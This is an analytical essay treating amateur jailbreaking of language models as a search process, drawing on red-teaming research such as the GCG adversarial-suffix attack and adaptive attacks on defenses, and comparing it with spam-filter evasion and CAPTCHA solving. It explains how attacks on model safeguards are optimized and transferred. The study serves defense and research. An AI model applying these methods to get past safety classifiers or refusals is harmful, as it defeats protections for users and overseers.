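# Amateur attackers as a search process against deployed AI models

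## Attacks as repeated trial, feedback and selection

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, and many add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Similar safeguards existed before chatbots. Email providers filter spam, websites use puzzles to keep out automated visitors, and game studios look for cheating software. People attack all of these systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, by hand or with automated tools.

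An amateur attacker attacks a system for curiosity, fun, status or small prizes, without inside access or a professional role as a criminal, security worker or researcher. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were breaking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The group included an artist, a game designer, students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, but also research scientists, a penetration tester and members of corporate red teams, so not all of them were amateurs. Most attacked models on their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also liked the attention that a good example brought them online. The interviewers looked for people who posted their work openly, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who keep quiet.

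One interviewee described the work as a "trance state of trial and error". Another spoke of gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, and of not getting stuck in a local maximum. The metaphor is partly accurate, because automated attacks are search procedures with exactly defined components, and most of these have a counterpart in what a hobbyist does.

### A loop of four steps

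Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses for language models and broke most of them. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human contestants, and describe all four as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes one or more inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising attempts, and updates the method for generating the next inputs.

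In the evolutionary search, a language model writes eight candidate attacks at a time. The program runs each candidate in the target system, and a second model rates the outcome from 1 to 10. The program puts the best candidates into a grid sorted by length and diversity, to keep strong attacks of different kinds. It then shows the first model a sample of earlier attacks with their ratings, and that model writes new ones.

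A hobbyist does much the same but keeps fewer records. Suppose the hobbyist wraps a forbidden request in a piece of fiction, and the reply covers most of it but leaves out one detail. The hobbyist keeps the fiction, rephrases the detail, and now has a hunch about what triggers a refusal. The hobbyist remembers the lesson, while the evolutionary search stores its lessons in a database. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model makes five tries per session, and training adjusts its weights across many sessions to retain what was learned.

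Someone who pastes a prompt from a forum and gives up when it fails doesn't use the result to improve the next attempt. Using earlier results can make later attempts more successful. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI report on an automated red-teaming system, compared two ways for an attacking language model to spend a fixed number of queries. A query was one input sent to the target together with whatever the target returned. Independent attempts succeeded on more test cases as the number of queries grew. Attempts that built on earlier results succeeded on even more, and the advantage was clearest when the number of queries was large. The attacker's weights were frozen, so it learned only by reading earlier results, as a person in a chat window does. However, the attacker's tool could return probabilities and judges' verdicts along with the target's replies,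 which is more than a chatbot user gets.

### What the attacker can see

Everything an attacker can observe that shows how well an attempt worked makes up the feedback channel. Its width depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's parameters, can inspect its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output.
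- With black-box access to scores, the attacker can send any input and gets back numbers, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible output.
- With black-box access to outputs only, the attacker gets the generated text or the final label and nothing else.

Researchers who attacked image classifiers had already made these distinctions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds another method, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes the same attack works on the real target. When an attack developed on one system also works on another, this is called transfer.

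Attackers usually need more queries when each one gives them less information. According to *Blacklight* (2020), even the most efficient black-box attacks on image classifiers sent thousands of queries to produce one adversarial image, and the number varied greatly with how much the target revealed. When a model refuses, a score can still show that a change moved it slightly closer to answering. With only a pass or fail, the attacker cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless idea. Nasr and colleagues found that a pass/fail score made their evolutionary search close to random guessing. Raw probabilities did not help the search much either, but the target's text output did, together with the second model's rating of it.

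This helps amateurs, who nearly always see only the outputs of hosted chatbots. A written refusal often shows which part of the request triggered it, and a person can read it without first building a scoring system. Some people also find ways to get more feedback. Inie and colleagues describe participants who recreated an application with hidden instructions they had written themselves, so that they could check whether an attack really got past those instructions. Amateurs with suitable hardware can also download an open-weight model, which gives them full white-box access to it.

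### How a gradient-based attack works

A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradients to decide which change to the input to try next. The standard example for language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the forbidden request as it is and adds a suffix, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that usually looks like gibberish. The search adjusts the suffix to minimize a loss:

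*L* = −log *p*(opening words of a compliant answer | request + suffix)

The loss falls as a compliant opening becomes more probable, on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will tend to continue. This loss also gives the search a number to improve long before the model produces anything harmful.

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement token would lower the loss. It shortlists the 256 most promising replacements per position, or 5,120 single-token changes for a 20-token suffix. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the version with the lowest loss for the next step. The trial runs are necessary because tokens are discrete, so swapping one is a large change, and the gradient is only reliable for small changes.

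Nasr and colleagues report that the algorithm uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. A person making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need about 178 days to make that many. This comparison makes the algorithm look a little less practical than it is, because its queries go to a copy of the model on the attacker's own machine, where no company can limit their rate or see them.

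Trying more varied changes can make an attack more successful with the same number of trials, which is relevant to human attackers too. GCG spreads its trials over the whole suffix, while AutoPrompt, an older method, tries all its replacements at one position picked in advance. Zou and colleagues used each method to optimize one suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 new ones against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model. The attack success rate, here the share of requests on which the attack worked, was 84% for GCG and 35% for AutoPrompt.

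Such a suffix is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. To make suffixes also transfer between models, Zou and colleagues optimized them against the summed losses of several open models, then tried them on commercial ones. At least one of their suffixes worked on 86.6% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2, all models of that year. More optimization did not always help. In one run, success on black-box models rose during the first half and then declined as the search began to fit quirks of the open models, even though the loss on those models never went back up.

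The same experiments included a small test of human search. When the suffixes failed on a request to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of these requests then worked. The researcher was an expert and had the algorithm's suffixes to build on, but the rewording took no special tools. Nasr and colleagues still judged gradient attacks on language models unreliable in 2025, and generally recommended methods that work directly on text.

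### Quantities for comparing attackers

The loop lets us describe very different attackers in the same terms. The table compares amateurs, who use a public chatbot, with GCG, which runs on a downloaded model.

| Quantity | Meaning | Amateurs with a public chatbot | GCG on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration time | Time from one attempt to the next attempt that uses what the first one taught | Long enough to read a reply and type again | One step, which takes 512 trials |
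| Parallel searchers | How many search at once | One person, or a large and loosely connected crowd | One search with 512 candidates per step |
| Richness of feedback | How much each attempt reveals | The text of the reply | Gradients and an exact loss |
| Selection pressure | How strongly the process keeps and copies the attempts that work and drops the rest | Uneven, since it depends on what people notice, post and copy | One candidate in 512 survives each step |
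| Sharing | How findings reach other searchers | Screenshots, forums, group chats | None, unless someone publishes the suffix |
| Transfer | Whether an attack found on one system works on another | Users find out by trying it elsewhere | Uncertain, and can decline with long optimization |

Whether a person or an automated attack looks more efficient can depend on whether we count queries or hours. GCG makes 256,000 queries but changes its suffix only 500 times, while an attentive person may learn something from every reply. The person therefore looks efficient per query, but a program can look far better per hour because it proposes attempts faster and doesn't need breaks. Nasr and colleagues name this difference in the resources each attempt takes as one of the main obstacles to comparing people and automated attacks fairly.

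### Many searchers and few ideas

A large number of searchers can make up for a low success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.001, one person who makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. A crowd of 500 such people makes 10,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000. The assumed value of *p* is not unreasonably low. In some of the contest challenges that Nasr and colleagues ran with GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded.

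Now suppose that all 500 people draw on the same 50 ideas, and that repeating an idea adds nothing. Their 10,000 messages then count as only 50 attempts, and the chance of success falls to about 5%. Adding 50 new ideas would nearly double that chance, but adding 500 people with the same ideas would not change it. A count of users or messages can therefore badly overstate how many different attacks a crowd has tried.

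The example simplifies reality in at least two ways. One is that repeating a prompt can help an attacker when the target's replies contain randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeatedly asked harmful questions with the same wording. The success rate was 100% when they only checked for the usual phrases of refusal, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% by an informal manual count. Some of those successes may be artifacts of sampling, such as incoherent answers that the grader missed, and the paper leaves this open. Still, asking again is a real attack, though it should work less well against a filter that always returns the same verdict on the same input.

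The other simplification is using a single value of *p*, when some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose *p* is 0.001 for half of them and 0.00001 for the rest. After 10,000 independent attempts on each, attackers will have succeeded on nearly all of the easier half but only about 10% of the harder half, or about 55% overall. The average success rate over many targets therefore climbs more slowly than the formula for one target suggests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier jailbreak experiments that showed this kind of slow climb. In those experiments, the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank as a power of the number of attempts.

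Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of software flaws, offer some evidence about how quickly one searcher stops finding new flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that the same person's chance of finding a new bug in a program fell sharply, faster than the rising rewards could offset, and concluded that companies gain from having many different researchers look. Bounty hunters include professionals, and software bugs are not jailbreaks, but the reasoning applies fairly well to amateur attacks on models. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that manual red-teaming can find valuable failures but explores only a small part of the possible prompts, and its automated search explicitly requires diversity and coverage.

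Selection pressure tends to reduce variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model against a defending model that also learned, and rewarded the attacker only for success. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning and took the average distance between attacks written for the same goal. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen to about 0.62 of its starting level in all three runs, while attack success against a fixed copy of the defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The decline was not immediate, and in two runs variety rose first. The experiment had only three runs and no comparison group under a different reward, so it cannot show that the reward caused the decline.

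Wallace and colleagues had the same problem at a much larger scale. Attackers trained against a single defender often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies, and adding many different defenders countered this. In a run with nine defenders, attacks found on one model did not always work on the other eight.

Amateurs spread out across models and goals without coordination because they want different things, but copying makes their attempts more alike. A participant in the study by Inie and colleagues compared the scene to improvised theater, in which a group plays with the same idea again and again, and websites where users vote on prompts strengthen this tendency. Copying also lets newcomers start from what already works. Whether copying helps or hurts the crowd overall depends on how many people go on to change what they copied.

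### Where the optimization picture fits loosely

An optimizer minimizes one fixed loss, but people who attack models have no common objective and sometimes change their minds about what they want. One interviewee wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a tender conversation between them instead, and liked that better, though the attempt had failed by its original goal. Corporate red teams were looking for failures in a product, while hobbyists often just wanted the model to obey. Even people who study red-teaming for a living come to it for different reasons. Those interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) mentioned European legal requirements, competitions they had entered, and a wish to fix the flaws that red-teaming turns up.

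Attacks also have no common stopping rule. GCG runs for its 500 steps, whereas most participants outside the professional teams told Inie and colleagues that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and stopped when the result seemed good enough. Most had no system for recording what they tried, though many thought they should have one. Much of what a person learns in an evening is therefore lost unless they post it. Developers also patch the target, so a prompt that worked last week may already be useless.

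A failed crowd attack is limited evidence that a safeguard works. If thousands of people have tried a chatbot and nobody has reported a certain kind of failure, the safeguard may be strong, or people may have had little interest in causing that failure. A contest reduces this ambiguity by fixing the goal and the scoring, but the scoring also affects which attacks contestants look for. Nasr and colleagues deducted points for every token in a successful attack, so their contestants kept shortening prompts that already worked. Effort still varied between challenges, and many submissions probably came from beginners or from people sending the same text repeatedly, so the average success rate per submission is a poor guide to what the best contestants could do.

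## Spammers and email filters

Email spam is a well-documented contest between attackers and a system that learns. Most spammers are commercial, and the programmer Paul Graham described them as businessmen in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). At most 15 in a million recipients responded, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalog, but spam was still profitable because sending it cost almost nothing. Spam still helps explain amateur attackers because researchers have measured parts of the search that are hard to observe among hobbyists, such as how many queries a good attack takes.

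### How a statistical filter scores a message

Graham first spent about six months writing rules by hand, such as one that looked for the word "click". The last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch this way, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. The statistical filter that replaced the rules learned from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. It gave every word a spam probability:

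*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

Here *b* and *g* are the number of times the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the number of messages in each collection. The factor of 2 makes the filter less likely to block legitimate mail. The filter also keeps every *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, so no single word can decide whether a message is spam.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It converts each probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies the odds together. If the product corresponds to a probability above 0.9, the filter treats the message as spam. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

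The table shows the calculation for a short imaginary message. The word probabilities are rounded values that Graham gives for words in a real piece of spam.

| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| promotion (0.99), investment (0.86), valuable (0.82) | 2,770 to 1 | 0.9996 |
| the same, plus shortest (0.05) | 146 to 1 | 0.993 |
| the same, plus sorry (0.08) | 12.7 to 1 | 0.93 |
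| the same, plus very (0.15) | 2.2 to 1 | 0.69 |

Three innocent words bring the message below the threshold, although the sales pitch is still there. The real message had more innocent words and more spammy ones, and it scored 0.9027, so the filter barely caught it.

The words a filter treats as innocent depend on whose mail it was trained on. One spam message got through to Graham because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname. Graham therefore wanted every user to have a separately trained filter. A spammer could tune a message to get past one filter, but it would not reliably get past the others.

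### Good word attacks

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter, which works much like Graham's, and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed this high rate partly to labeling errors.

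They began with a spammer who gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them that the filters had come to associate them with spam. Common English words worked, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them. The best lists used two public sources, ranking words by how frequent they were in ordinary English text relative to an archive of spam. With such lists, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. These figures somewhat overstate the spammer's chances, because the list that needed 112 words against naive Bayes needed 735 against maximum entropy, and a spammer without feedback could not know which list to choose.

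A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see whether the filter marks them as spam. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of pass/fail feedback almost useless for their evolutionary search against language models. Lowd and Meek learned much more from it by first constructing a borderline message, where a single word could change how the filter classified it. Adding one word to that message shows whether the filter counts the word as innocent. A slower version of the attack also compares words with each other to find the strongest innocent words.

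| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

About 3,000 queries roughly halved the number of words needed to get spam past the naive Bayes filter, and halving it again took almost 59,000 more. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat with queries because it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer could find those words by querying. Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on how often the spammer can use the result. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

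Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer who added up to 100 words to each message from a list of 1,000. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on which list the spammer used, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. As a defense, they retrained the filters on data that included 5,000 recent messages, among them the padded spam, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, but the simulated spammer kept using the old word list. Retraining works only if the defender iterates faster than the spammer, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed this "(and hope!)". Chatbot developers now rely on a similar assumption when they rapidly retrain safeguards against new jailbreaks.

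Retraining on padded spam can also make a filter less accurate. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which added words biased a filter toward calling messages spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek considered giving attackers unreliable answers instead, but a patient spammer can repeat each query and average the results, and the extra mistakes also affect ordinary users.

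### Which techniques died out

These experiments simulated spammers, while *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) examined what real ones did. Pu and Webb used spam from SpamArchive, a public collection, averaging 38,889 messages a month. They ran it through SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of tests, each for a particular feature of spam, and tracked how often each of 495 tests matched over time. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008), which repeated the study on other mail, reports that in Pu and Webb's study 236 of the features (48%) declined to zero or nearly zero, 64 (13%) persisted through the end of the period, and 195 (39%) fluctuated or showed a mixture of trends.

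Pu and Webb compared this to biological evolution, with filters as part of the environment. The use of HTML, the formatting code in emails, to disguise suspicious words became more common in 2003 and then slowly declined, which they attributed to filters becoming able to detect it. Illegal characters in subject lines, by contrast, remained common even though filters detected them. One possible reason is that SpamAssassin adds up points from all its tests and usually blocks a message at 5 points, so a message with a detectable trick can still get through if the rest of it scores low.

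Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested this explanation in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010) by running six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Most techniques became less common after a release began to detect them. They also found that tests for HTML disguises first appeared in the June 2004 release, which they took as support for Pu and Webb. The timing fits only loosely, since the disguises had begun to decline at the end of 2003. Other filters may have caught them earlier, or spammers may have dropped them for another reason. The use of illegal characters in subject lines rose after SpamAssassin began checking for them in 2003, and fell only after 2008.

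Selection was also slow and uneven. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Yet in 2010, older releases still did better than the newest one on about 40% of messages. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers kept using old bulk-mail software because they either did not know the newer techniques or still believed in the old ones.

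The share of techniques that died out depends on definitions. Irwin and Friedman counted 51% as extinct and 31% as persistent, but they had to invent their own criteria because Pu and Webb had not published theirs. Irwin and Friedman's criteria classed a technique as extinct even if it had never appeared in their mail.

### What a spammer can observe

A spammer can open an account with a large email provider, send test messages to it, and check whether they arrive in the inbox or the spam folder. This feedback is direct but covers only one account, and filters that adapt to each user may treat the same message differently in other accounts.

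Delivery reports cover every message but don't show whether it reached the inbox. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Each computer reported to Storm's operators whether the receiving mail server had accepted a message or returned an error. But a server can accept a message and then file it as junk, as Gmail did with much of Storm's mail. Only 0.00683% of the pharmacy advertisements that Storm sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox. An operator who relied on the reports would have counted many junked messages as successes. The website 150sec describes a more informative signal, an invisible image that loads from the spammer's server when someone opens the email, showing which version got through.

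Sales matter most to a commercial spammer, but they are the weakest signal per message. Kanich and colleagues changed the links in some of Storm's spam so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one person per 12.4 million messages. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

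Suppose the operators had used two equally good wordings, each in half of these messages. They would expect 14 sales from each, but chance would produce a split of 18 to 10, or a more uneven one, about 18% of the time. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the operators may have seen some 1,900 sales in the same period, enough to compare a few sales pitches but far too few to test thousands of words one at a time. The operators also could not tell from a missing sale whether the filter had blocked the message or the recipient wasn't interested.

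Clicks were more frequent, at roughly one visiting computer per 33,000 messages, but they were noisy. Automated crawlers, many probably run by security companies and researchers, made 87% of the page requests on the pharmacy site. Most people who clicked did so within a day, but one in ten took between a week and a month.

Spammers made so few sales that they had to send mail in huge volumes to stay in business. At the going rate of about $80 per million messages, sending the pharmacy advertisements would have cost more than $25,000, around ten times what they brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, and so paid no one for delivery. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, who also studied Storm from the inside, found more than 90 types of campaigns and 630 million target addresses.

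### The defender's loop

Filter operators run a search of their own, and they have sources of information that spammers lack. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), describe the system that Facebook used against spam, phishing and fake accounts. By March 2011 it was making 25 billion checks a day. Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases:

- Attack: the attack is running and Facebook has not noticed it.
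- Detect: Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model.
- Defense: the response blocks the attack, and the attacker may not know this yet.
- Mutate: the attacker has found out and is looking for a way around the response.

Facebook tried to shorten the Attack and Detect phases, during which the attacker has the advantage, and to lengthen the other two. User reports helped with detection, including clicks on a spam button and less explicit signs such as rejected friend requests. Simple counts reached the classifiers within 10 to 15 milliseconds, more complex measures took 5 to 10 seconds, and statistics that combined many users' actions took up to a day. Attackers could submit false reports, so Facebook considered the reputation of the person reporting and limited how many reports one person could make.

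Stein and colleagues were willing to give up some accuracy for speed. They preferred a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate activity today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one that wrongly blocks 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In one phishing attack they describe, the attackers took over more and more accounts until Facebook detected them in the eighth hour. Email defenders could also be quick. Of the Storm computers that were added to a widely used blacklist while Kanich and colleagues were watching, half were added within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions.

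Facebook hid its response to lengthen the Defense phase. The owner of a suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but the intended victims could not. A test message to another account the attacker controlled could therefore give a false result. Game studios similarly withhold feedback by delaying bans. To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook relied on features that are hard to change. An attacker can easily reword a message, but needs a network of hijacked computers or proxies to send it from many internet addresses.

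Lowd and Meek's method requires a truthful verdict on every query, so concealing responses undermines it. Concealment probably also leaves some innocent users unaware that nobody is receiving their messages. Stein and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, reported no experiment comparing attackers who faced hidden responses with those who faced visible ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Machine-written spam

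Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could disguise a list of innocent words by having a language model write sentences around them. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates that, by April 2025, language models had generated at least 51% of the spam it examined and 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which the sender typically poses as a colleague or business partner. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, analyzed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. They could not be certain how each email was written, so they calibrated three detection methods on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and on machine-written examples of their own.

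Attackers used the models to polish their language and to produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) says the attackers appear to have been testing which wording gets past defenses and attracts more clicks, similar to A/B testing in marketing. This is plausible, but variants alone do not show that anyone measured the results and kept the best. Storm's software already made every message different in 2008, only so that filters could not recognize identical copies. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports the lead researcher's view that AI has improved the quality of the emails more than it has changed the attackers' strategies.

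Better wording can still help with evasion. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which keyword and fixed-rule filters became much less reliable after a language model rephrased the messages. The paper also tested language models as filters. They detected phishing well without special training but struggled to separate spam from legitimate mail, a distinction that is partly a matter of taste. The Columbia data cannot show how much spam now gets through, because they contain only emails that Barracuda caught.

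Machine-written text is not necessarily more persuasive, either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a program searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write a personal message. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, whether people or language models wrote the generic ones. The gain came from the personal details, which used to take a human attacker time to collect. So far, there is good evidence that language models have changed the wording of spam and made it easier to vary and personalize, but little evidence that spammers now learn more from each attempt.

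### Amateurs and the same filters

An amateur could have carried out some of these attacks. The best word lists built without feedback required only public text and an archive of spam. At one test message a minute, the faster attack on naive Bayes, with 3,083 queries, would take about 51 hours. A few friends could split that work, or a simple script could do it. The slower attack, with 61,982 queries, would take 43 days without a break.

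Amateurs also don't need a trick to work for long. A commercial spammer needs one that keeps working for millions of messages, so retraining the filter can destroy most of its value. Someone who wants to get a single message through, or post a screenshot of a chatbot breaking its rules, may succeed before the defender reacts. Retraining then mainly limits how many other people can copy the trick.

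The closest thing to an amateur crowd in these studies is the ordinary Facebook users who passed on chain letters, often because the text promised a donation to charity or threatened the loss of an account. Stein and colleagues saw such letters grow to between 1% and 5% of all user communication within minutes. The wording changed as people reposted it, and there was usually no single author to trace. Software that looks for approximate matches still caught the letters fairly well, because the people who spread them were not trying to get past a filter. Versions survived because people wanted to repost them, which did not make them harder to detect.

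## CAPTCHA solving by people and by programs

Spammers who send from webmail need many accounts, and email providers guard their sign-up pages with CAPTCHAs ("Completely Automated Public Turing tests to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). A website generates and grades these tests automatically, and they should be easy for people and hard for programs. Early ones asked visitors to type out distorted letters. Newer ones ask them to click every picture of an object, such as a bus, or to drag a puzzle piece into a gap.

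Anyone who answers a CAPTCHA learns within seconds whether they passed. Facebook could hide its response from a suspected phisher, but a sign-up page has to show real visitors whether they can continue. An attacker therefore gets a truthful pass or fail for every answer. The result does not show why an answer failed, but someone who only wants to get past the test has little need to know.

### Paying people for answers

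Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested eight services that paid people to solve CAPTCHAs for customers. They collected about 7,500 examples of each CAPTCHA used by 25 popular websites and by reCAPTCHA, which many other sites used. For up to 133 days, they sent each solving service one CAPTCHA every five minutes. They counted the services' most common answer as correct. When they checked a sample by hand, that answer was wrong about 8% of the time, so the accuracy figures are approximate.

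The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs, and customers did not pay for wrong answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20 seconds. Seven of the eight services got 86–89% of their answers right, or slightly more, and the eighth got about 80%. Paying more did not necessarily get faster answers. The $20 service had a median of 9.4 seconds, and a $1 service had a median of 9.6 seconds when the researchers paid it a small premium for priority.

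The workers came mostly from China, India and other low-wage countries. Employers had paid as much as $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs in 2007, but by 2010 $0.75 was common. At 12 seconds each, that comes to about 22 cents an hour.

Each answer from a paid CAPTCHA solver got one customer past one test, and the next test cost the same again. The solvers got better with practice. When Motoyama and colleagues invented a test with pictures of cats and dogs, one service's error rate fell over 12 days. But the solvers were learning to take the test as intended, not searching for a weakness in it, so their progress revealed no flaw for the website to fix.

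A CAPTCHA that people will solve for a tenth of a cent still makes an attack more expensive. Using the sales figures from the Storm study, Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a spam message earned about $0.00001. At that rate, a spammer who paid $0.001 in CAPTCHA solving for an account would need to send about 100 messages to break even, and would lose money if the provider closed the account sooner. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that 5 to 10 large customers, out of thousands, generated 75% of its traffic.

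### Why early programs lost to cheap labor

Websites that use CAPTCHAs invent new tests and attackers have to recognize what is in them, the reverse of spam filtering, where the filter has to recognize what spammers invent. Motoyama and colleagues bought Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums, whose developer had kept updating its CAPTCHA solvers as forums changed their tests. In August 2009 the developer added a connection to human solving services. Another program, written specifically to solve reCAPTCHA, solved 30% of challenges from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. reCAPTCHA changed its images again within six weeks of a blog post about the program.

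Suppose a program costs *F* to build and *m* per successful solve to run, while a person charges *h* per solve. If *h* is larger than *m*, the program pays for itself after

*N* = *F* / (*h* − *m*)

successful solves. Motoyama and colleagues took *F* as $10,000, *h* as $0.0005, the lowest wage they found, and *m* as practically zero. The program then needs 20 million successes, or more than 65 million attempts if it succeeds 30% of the time. They expected websites to change the test long before that. The service owner they interviewed had tried automated solvers and called them "a big waste of time".

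### Programs that recognize pictures

By 2016, Google was replacing the distorted text in reCAPTCHA with pictures. A visitor saw one sample picture and nine candidates, and had to select the candidates with similar content. The program in *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) used image-recognition software to get descriptive tags for the pictures, then chose the candidates whose tags fit best. Because Google reused many pictures, the program also compared them with 3,000 that the researchers had labeled by hand. It solved 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds each. A version that used no online services solved 41.57%, at almost no cost.

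For comparison, the researchers sent 700 challenges to one of the human services from the 2010 study, at $2 per 1,000. Its workers solved 321 of them, or 46% (the paper gives 44.3%), in an average of 22.5 seconds. A free program was already about as good, though the workers were probably new to this kind of test and might have improved.

The researchers also searched for a weakness in how Google chose which test to show. Google assessed each visitor's browser and cookies, and gave trusted visitors only a checkbox to click. Sivakorn and colleagues varied the reported browser version, screen size, mouse movements and cookies, and noted which test Google showed. A tracking cookie of a certain age was enough to get the checkbox, even with no browsing history. With a supply of such cookies, one machine could pass more than 52,000 checkboxes a day. Unlike a purchased answer, which works only once,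 this method kept working until the researchers reported it and Google changed its system.

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types they had found on popular websites, then compared the results with published figures for programs.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
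|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is probably biased in the programs' favor. The programs' figures come from separate papers that attacked different sets of challenges, and the human participants were ordinary web users, not practiced solvers. For distorted text, "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with each other, and it rises to 73–90% or more if capitalization is ignored. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, the fastest people were quicker than the program.

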